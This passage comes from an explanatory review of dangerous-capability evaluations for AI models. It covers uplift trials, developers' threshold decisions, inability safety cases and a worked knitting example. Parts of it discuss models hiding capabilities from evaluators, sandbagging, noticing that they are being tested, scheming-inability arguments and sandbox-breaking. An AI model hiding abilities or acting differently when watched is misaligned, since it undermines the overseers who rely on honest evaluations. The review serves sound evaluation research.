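The small number of successes is enough to explain why the trial found no significant difference in the core tasks, but not why so few people with models succeeded. Only 4 of those 77 people did, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. The work was harder than the forecasters expected, and missing skills and poor elicitation are both plausible reasons. A third group, in which experienced users operated the models on the novices' behalf, would help separate the two.

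Later improvements in models can't explain why tests from the same period disagree, but they limit how far the trial's results apply to newer models. For another series of Anthropic trials, on reconstructing a virus, the review lists an uplift of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Laboratory trials can also misestimate uplift. Ho and Berg note that a trial may overestimate it by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or underestimate it by giving people less time than a determined attacker would take. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory but barred participants from studying the tasks outside sessions.

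### Whether such trials should be routine

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run uplift trials as routinely as they report benchmark scores. They argue that benchmarks leave out what a person contributes, and that red-teaming usually stops once a model produces harmful text, without testing whether anyone could use it. They recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, so that researchers can tell whether people add to the model's work or just pass it on. A trial should also be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern. The laboratory trial had a much lower chance than that of detecting a doubling.

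Delay is a serious objection to these trials. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who helped run the trial, accepts that such studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It suggests a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. A developer could then compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of the models in the most recent trial.

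Trials are also expensive. OpenAI found that most of its costs came from security and paying participants, though GovAI regards a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. Walsh adds that developers have a conflict of interest if they fund trials of their own models, while independent researchers may not have access to unreleased ones. Larger trials are also riskier when they involve hazardous tasks, because every new participant learns something about those tasks. This is partly why OpenAI kept its trial small.

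To avoid a full trial for every release, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights estimated from earlier trials. Developers would run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crossed a threshold. There is little data for estimating the weights, since their review lists only nine evaluations, on a variety of tasks, and four of those report no uplift ratio. The method also works only if benchmark scores predict what people can achieve with a model's help. In the laboratory trial, models that outscored experts on written questions did not measurably help novices finish the core tasks.

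## What developers have concluded, and on which formats

Laboratory trials take too long to run before every release, so developers mostly rely on faster tests to decide whether a new model has a hazardous capability. Developers choose which results to publish, and many appear in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. System cards show which formats developers use and what conclusions developers reach, but not how often those conclusions are right, since nobody knows a new model's true abilities.

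### How much of the testing was closed-ended

In June 2025, Ho and Berg classified the biological-risk evaluations in the system cards of leading developers. Closed-ended questions that a program can grade, such as multiple choice, made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

These percentages come from very few evaluations: four out of ten for Claude Opus 4, two out of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four out of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also depend on how one counts. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, as a single evaluation. Counting the four parts separately would raise Anthropic's share to seven out of thirteen, or 54%. Four other developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not published anything about whether they ran such tests.

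Closed-ended questions also differ in difficulty. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, comes in three versions. A model either picks the one correct statement, picks every correct statement in a list, or writes an answer that a grader marks against a rubric. Ho and Berg note that picking every correct statement was harder for models than either of the other versions. So a model that fails a closed-ended test may still be able to answer open questions.

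Developers have practical reasons to use closed-ended questions. Ho and Berg point out that only these tests allow easy numerical comparisons between developers and over time, and outsiders can usually look at sample questions to judge what a score means. Reusing an existing test is also easier than inventing one.

Anthropic has since largely replaced fixed questions with longer tasks in its evaluations for chemical and biological risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists seven kinds of these evaluations, and only the VCT is a set of multiple-choice questions. Automatic grading remains common, and Anthropic classes five of the seven kinds as automated.

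### Whether the results supported the conclusions

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their results implied safety. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturated. OpenAI concluded, without explaining its reasoning, that its models were close to its threshold for concern but had not crossed it. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area. It mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published only scores on six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them to human scores.

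In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic warned that LAB-Bench had become too easy a test to rule out dangerous abilities. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same test, and did not repeat the warning.

If a developer doesn't state a threshold, outsiders can't check its conclusion. Poor elicitation can also make the conclusion wrong. Stein-Perlman describes how Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving it several attempts instead of one. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests, though Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman acknowledges picking these examples because they were striking, so they show that developers sometimes underestimate their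 models, but not how often.

A developer can also reach the right conclusion from a badly run test. Meta used poor elicitation on some hacking tests, and other researchers later got far higher scores on the same tests. Stein-Perlman still thinks the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests had not shown this. The absence of harm after a model's release doesn't prove that the evaluations behind the release were sensitive enough.

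Secrecy makes these reports harder to assess. Ho and Berg accept that some details of biological tests could help an attacker, but developers also left out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores or who did the red-teaming. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test too little, because finding a dangerous ability means adding safeguards that slow them down, and suggest that evaluations by outside organisations may deserve more trust.

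### When developers could no longer rule a capability out

Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a danger threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore use lighter protections only if it concluded that the model lacked the dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic had said that Sonnet 3.7 was below its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could not say the same of Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg quote its statement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had the ability, but applied ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, as a precaution. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model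 was below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) explains why the company changed its policy. It had expected that a model would either clearly reach a threshold or clearly fall short, but the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not strong evidence of high risk either. A large laboratory trial Anthropic had supported was too slow and too ambiguous to settle the question.

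Anthropic called this range the "zone of ambiguity". It could add its own safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty made it harder to persuade other developers and governments to act. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces nonbinding public safety goals and requires a report on overall risk every three to six months.

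Anthropic attributed the change partly to uncertain measurement, but also to a political climate opposed to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. It still uses capability thresholds, so it must decide whether each model has reached them. If the thresholds are ambiguous, the company has more discretion over decisions in which it has a commercial interest.

OpenAI used similar wording about hacking in 2026. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level of its safety framework. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing Astra two days later, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

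Opus 4's developer said it was "not possible" to rule out a capability and left the question open while a precaution was in place. Astra's developer said it "cannot rule out" a capability and made a formal designation less than four weeks later. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this wording alone whether a developer has weak evidence or is close to deciding that the ability is present.

### The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short

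Anthropic still claims that its models lack the capability defined by CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need to design and deploy such a weapon. This definition states the ability, its level and the users' resources. Anthropic makes no such claim about CB-1, the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training.

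In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy, so decisions before and after that update may not have used exactly the same standard.

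Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. The table lists the evaluations it published, with separate rows for red-teaming by experts and by the company's science fellows.

| Evaluation | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Long dialogues with search and research tools; the experts rate the result | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for usefulness in biology; no expert gave a 4 |
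| Red-teaming by Anthropic's science fellows | Same kind of dialogue, with similar instructions | Plans only marginally feasible |
| Planning exercise | Teams work with the model for 16 hours and graders score their plans | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists |
| Two long virology tasks | Agent tasks | 0.81 and 0.87; the mark for concern was 0.80 |
| VCT | Multiple choice, with images | 0.58; experts averaged 0.22 |
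| Evading DNA screening | Design task with automatic grading | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens; the lower mark required all 10 |
| RNA design | Agent task with data and programming tools | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Agent task with programming tools | Better than a standard prediction program |

Mythos 5.1 reached at least the lower mark on every automated test except the one on DNA screening. Anthropic distrusts that test too, because its automatic grading may reject valid designs and accept some that would not work. The company plans to stop using the test.

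The high scores don't show that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-2. Anthropic says the tests on RNA and virus shells measure skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing new agents. Such a test can support the claim that a model lacks this capability only if the model fails it, and Mythos 5.1 did well on both. The claim that it hasn't reached CB-2 is therefore based mainly on what people saw when they worked with it.

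They reported that it rarely had new ideas and tended to return to the same design whatever the prompt. It went along with weak questions, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found. It also gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and ignored limits such as the available laboratory space. Better prompts and harness reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

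### How strong the human evidence is

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2. They mainly objected that the decision depended on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten.

In chemistry, two of the three experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, a 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, and the third gave it a 0. Because they disagreed so much, the result depends heavily on which experts Anthropic asked. None of the experts gave the model a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. If there were ten experts and they judged independently, up to 26% of similar experts might still give it a 4.

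Most of the people in these exercises also used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous tasks. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version than in the final one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in the final version, so using the earlier version probably doesn't explain them all.

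The planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the claim that the capability is absent. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

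That sounds close to replacing scarce expertise, though the specialists were not necessarily world-leading. The exercise was also too small to be conclusive. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. Every team had the model, so the scores don't show how much it helped the generalists, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

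The reviewers also objected to the computing budget in the RNA test. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at about $50. They estimated that people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, it is more useful to compare the model's budget with what the users covered by the claim could spend. A well-resourced team could spend far more than $50.

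Anthropic also ran the same test with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which suggests that the two-hour scores were not its limit. However, a larger budget would probably not have changed the decision, because the model had already reached the lower threshold for concern with the smaller budget and Anthropic did not rely on this test to show that the ability was absent.

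The reviewers' last objection was that no outside organisation had published an assessment of the biological evidence or Anthropic's conclusion, although METR had done outside testing on AI research. External experts took part in the biology exercises, but an expert who rates one scenario has not checked whether all the evidence, including what Anthropic withheld, supports the decision.

Anthropic restricted access to biology research abilities more tightly for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for its weaker models, despite its claim that the capability was absent. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1, while the general public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters. If the claim is wrong, the filters and vetting still offer some protection.

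### Mythos 5.2 in November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new system card on a larger planning exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

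No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found poor judgement about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. But the teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools, which Anthropic said was not necessarily the model's fault. This trouble may partly explain the low feasibility scores.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint in 2025. Without a mark set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is far below the threshold or just short of it.

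Anthropic has another threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI research, and did not treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached it. thezvi objects that an estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate is below the threshold, but the interval doesn't rule out a true value above it. By thezvi's account, Anthropic acknowledged the day after the release, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, so finding that the current model fell short was not enough to show that the threshold was unmet.

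The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the new model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. It could also make null results weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, as Kaur warned.

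## How to build and test an argument that a capability is absent

A low score supports a decision only if someone explains why a dangerous model would have scored higher. A safety case sets out that explanation. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, whose conclusion is that the system can't do what the harm would require.

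### The steps of the argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide an inability argument into six premises:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified strategies that users or the AI system itself could use to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
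4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them for as long as the developer offers it, even if it learns from use or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real users.

One of their example proxy tasks is to score above 50% on a set of questions about developing biological weapons. The developer whose model got 53 of 200 microbiology questions right could therefore use that result in the argument, but it would support only the third premise, and only if the developer had fine-tuned the model first.

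Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, make the same kind of argument for hacking in more detail. They start with risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer chooses how to run these tasks, for instance with an agent working alone or with people using the model. The results have to show that the model doesn't raise the data analyst to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience.

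For each of these steps, Goemans and colleagues give side-claims, which state why the step is legitimate, and defeaters, which are reasons it might not be. One defeater is that developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on. The table shows which assumption at each step lacks support if the developer has tested only a few formats.

| Step | What the developer has to show | What a few formats leave unsupported |
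|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest ways for users to cause the harm | That users would need the kind of help these formats test |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them can't help with the real task | That a model with the ability would show it in these formats |
| Evaluation | The chosen set-ups cover how users would work with the model | That dialogues or agent tasks would not give a better result |
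| Elicitation | The score is close to the best that these users could get | That the format itself is not holding the score down |
| Conclusion | The risk is acceptable for the whole period of use | That new tools will not open up an easier format |

For the evaluation step, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, require either that the tasks cover every relevant ability or that the developer has good reason to think a model that does badly on the existing tasks would also do badly on the missing ones. A developer with two formats has to take the second option, which requires evidence about how well scores on one format predict scores on another. Goemans and colleagues would use expert opinion to support the choice of set-ups, but they list "How many evaluation setups are enough?" among the questions they can't answer.

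Google DeepMind has published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacks the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They thought the evaluations gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks in the test suite, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in use. The tests of awareness covered a narrow range, and the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a similar objection to an inability argument, which is that two of its claims depend on the same method of proxy evaluation, so both can be wrong if that method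 misses an ability.

### The easier-task argument

A developer might reply that one format is enough if the test is easy. Luca Righetti gives the short version in *dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024): "If an AI fails, it's probably safe". In full, the argument is:

1. If a user could do the harmful task with this model, the model would pass this simpler test.
2. The model fails the simpler test.
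3. Therefore no user could do the harmful task with this model.

Suppose that if any user could do the harmful task with the model, the model would pass a simpler test, and that the model fails this test. It follows that no user can do the harmful task with the model. The argument is valid regardless of how many question formats the test uses. Similarly, someone who can't lift a 20-kilogram barbell doesn't need to be tested with a 50-kilogram one, or with sandbags of various weights.

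The weak point is the first premise. Suppose an agent has to write a program using a software library released after its training. It scores no better than chance on a closed-book quiz about the library. But when it has the manual and can run code, it looks up the functions and uses the error messages to revise the program until it works. People find the quiz easier than the programming, because people who can write such programs have usually learnt the library first. The agent can write the program without having learnt the library first, so its failure on the quiz doesn't rule out success at the task.

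The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also answer questions despite the missing knowledge when they were given a passage containing the answer. Righetti acknowledges a similar problem with a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, on which models did worse than researchers with doctorates. The researchers could use tools but the models couldn't, so the models might have scored much higher with web search.

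The test must therefore be easier than the harmful task, measure something that every route to the harmful result requires, and give the model the same tools it would have in use. A smaller version of the real task usually meets these conditions better than a quiz. For the programming agent, this could mean writing a ten-line program, with the manual and the ability to run code. If the agent fails that, it is very unlikely to manage a thousand lines. Clymer and colleagues recommend such easier versions for measuring the margin of safety, the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous.

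Users can also supply what a model lacks. A model that fails a quiz on facts may still be a good planner, and a user who can look up the facts may need only the plan. Failing a test of one component supports the argument only if neither the user nor the tools could supply that component.

Few premises of this kind hold without exception, so an evaluator should treat the first premise as a rate. Of the models that would enable users to do the harmful task, some share would pass the simpler test. That share is the test's sensitivity, and the evaluator can estimate it with positive controls. A single control that can do the task but fails the test shows that the premise has exceptions. The easier-task argument can therefore justify using one format, but only if the evaluator has unusually good evidence about that format.

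### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. When a model fails, there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators elicited its best performance, and more training, better software or a new way of using it might let it succeed. In one of their examples, Project Naptime, better tools and several attempts together raised the score from 5% to 100%. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

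The view that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability is now common. Mahran (2026) calls it a "commonplace" in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the UK AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

People who write safety cases don't claim certainty either. Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their template could be false, but they think it is still useful because it makes explicit an argument that developers already rely on, so critics can see exactly where to disagree with it. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies.

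Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify which absence claim they mean. Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't establish the absolute claim, that no elicitation by anyone would ever reveal the ability. But a developer deciding on safeguards usually needs only the weaker claim that users with stated resources couldn't elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle support such a claim about misuse of an existing model, if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model that don't refuse. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and that the evaluations of 2024 were very likely to miss important threats or abilities.

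The remaining question is how much harder the evaluators tried than attackers would, and how good their methods were. The answer depends partly on who has access to the model. Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause the harm even if anyone could download it. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers with their own copy have essentially the same means as the evaluators. The developer then can't rely on an advantage over attackers and needs a wide margin of safety instead.

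OpenAI tried to meet this standard before releasing its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at biology, using web browsing, and at hacking, using coding tools. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. This is good evidence that OpenAI's methods at the time did not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level. The conclusion that gpt-oss is also below "High" is less secure, because it depends on the judgement about o3 as well, and Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI for not explaining that judgement for biological risk.

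Shah and colleagues recommend that evaluators put in as much effort as a motivated attacker would. They acknowledge that further improvement is always possible, so evaluators have no obvious stopping point.

More effort may not help if the model is hiding its ability. Mahran proves, for an idealised evaluator and model, that a model can imitate a weaker one if it can distinguish everything its evaluator can. It can always ignore distinctions that the weaker model can't detect. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test will reveal it, so a claim of absence based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating. The result applies to hiding that survives elicitation, and fine-tuning has often undone the artificial hiding in password-locked models.

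Balesni and colleagues explain why fine-tuning protects better against a model hiding a capability in some formats than in others. A model that gives good answers to the training questions should find it hard to fail test questions drawn from the same source. Evaluators can easily draw both sets from the same source when the questions are multiple-choice and the model answers in one step. In a long agent task, the model's own earlier actions lead it into situations the training examples didn't cover, and an advanced model might notice the change and start underperforming again. Fine-tuning therefore protects best in one-step multiple-choice tests, which are very unlike most real use.

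### A protocol

The following steps would give a claim about users with stated resources much better support than a score from one or two formats.

1. Define the claim and the universe of formats. The claim needs an ability, a level and the users' resources, and the universe is the list of ways those users could put the task to the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capabilities that doesn't mention elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. If the list is short enough, the evaluator should test every format on it and so avoid generalising from a sample.

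2. Set the equivalence margin before seeing any results, because it determines which scores would refute the claim.

3. Write matched items, with the same content in every format. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe practice at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute keeps separate questions for writing example prompts, for improving the elicitation and for the final test. It typically collects five answers to each question. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts also mark about 50 of its answers to check the automatic grader.

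4. Raise the effort until scores level off. Goemans and colleagues would keep revising prompts, tools and training until further work brings little improvement. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that they had to do this separately for each model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that people can help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability, such as a test meant to block bots. This is impractical for hundreds of tasks but feasible for a few.

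5. Run positive controls through every format with the same effort, and record which formats miss which controls.

6. Estimate the variance between formats from the controls' scores. If models differ a lot in which format suits them, no single format can stand in for the rest.

7. Fine-tune the model on the task, with demonstrations of more than one method. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at solving physics problems with equations but good at simulating them on a computer. If every demonstration used equations, training could make the model less likely to try the method that works.

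8. Ask outsiders to refute the claim. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against important parts of the original. Their whole review took about four person-months.

9. State an expiry date, and say what would end the claim sooner. Clymer and colleagues want a new assessment whenever a developer extends the period of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks for recent and reproducible evidence, because developers often discover new capabilities only under realistic conditions. Models also improve. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year, and by early 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests.

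### A worked case

Suppose a developer wants to show that a small model, K, can't correct faulty knitting patterns. All the figures here are invented. The task is harmless, so the evaluator can test it directly instead of using a proxy. For a hazardous task, the developer would also have to show that failure on the proxy implies failure on the real task.

The users are hobby knitters who want to correct written patterns of up to 40 rows. They have a chat window and ordinary agent software, can spend up to $50 on computing per pattern, and can't fine-tune the model. Checking a correction takes an evening of knitting, and in a survey the knitters say they wouldn't use a model that was right less than one time in ten, so the evaluator sets the margin at 10% success on a single attempt. The universe contains ten formats: multiple choice, fill-in, open-ended answers, dialogue and agent tasks,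 each with and without a library of knitting manuals.

The evaluator collects 160 unpublished patterns, each by a different designer so that the results are close to independent. Forty are for demonstrations, 40 for improving the prompts and software, and 80 for the final test in all ten formats. A program that counts stitches checks the written corrections. In multiple choice, K gets each question three times, with new wrong options each time, and has to answer correctly all three times, so guessing would solve only one pattern in 64.

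If K's true success rate were 10%, it would solve three or fewer of the 80 patterns only 3.5% of the time. The evaluator therefore decides in advance that the claim fails if K solves more than three in any format. Testing ten formats doesn't require a stricter limit, because if K's true rate were 10% in just one of them, its chance of staying within the limit in all ten would be at most 3.5%.

The evaluator next raises the budget on the 40 patterns set aside for this purpose. As an agent with the library, K solves none of them at $1 per pattern and one at each of $10, $50 and $200. The evaluator uses the $200 setting for the final test, so that the claim doesn't depend on knitters spending no more than $50.

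The positive controls are 12 earlier models that knitters have used to repair real patterns. A control counts as detected if it solves at least four of the 80 patterns, the same result that would refute the claim for K.

| Format | K, no library | K, with library | Controls detected, no library | Controls detected, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
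| Fill-in | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Open-ended answer | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Multi-turn dialogue | 1 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Agent task | 1 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

K stays within the limit in every format. Without the library, multiple choice and fill-in together detect only 7 of the 12 controls, while all ten formats together detect all 12. The 95% lower bounds on sensitivity are 32% for those two formats and 78% for all ten. Using these lower bounds, an evaluator who starts from even odds that K has the ability would put the probability at 41% after K fails in the two formats and 18% after it fails in all ten. Both probabilities may be too low, because knitters had already found the controls useful, and the controls' ability may be easier to bring out than a hidden ability in K would be.

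Differences between models account for 45% of the variance in the controls' scores, differences between formats for 30%, and the model × format interaction for 25%. With only one format, therefore, 45% of the variance in scores would reflect ability. Averaging over ten formats raises this to 89%. Because the interaction is large, the evaluator also couldn't have picked one format as the easiest for every model.

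The evaluator then fine-tunes K on the 40 demonstrations, half of which recount the stitches row by row and half redraw the pattern as a diagram. Afterwards K solves at most three of the 80 patterns in any format. To check whether the training can reveal a hidden ability, a colleague makes a copy of K that corrects patterns only when given a password. The same training raises the copy's score without the password from 1 to 46 out of 80. The method therefore works against one artificial kind of hiding, but it may not work against others.

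Finally, three outside teams have two weeks to try to refute the claim, with a prize for success. Their best idea is to turn each written pattern into a grid of symbols, a format that was not on the evaluator's list. K solves three of the 80 patterns this way, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 9.4%, just below the margin. One more success would have refuted the claim. The evaluator adds grids as an eleventh format and, because the result was close, limits the claim to six months, ending on 1 September.

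The evaluator still can't defend the sentence "K can't correct knitting patterns". With the control results published next to it, this one is defensible:

> With 95% confidence, K corrects fewer than 10% of faulty written knitting patterns of up to 40 rows on a single attempt, in each of the 11 formats we tested. This claim applies to hobby knitters who spend up to $50 per pattern and don't fine-tune K. It assumes that they find no better method than we and three outside teams did, and that K was not hiding the ability in a way that survived our fine-tuning. The claim expires on 1 September, or earlier if K or its tools change.
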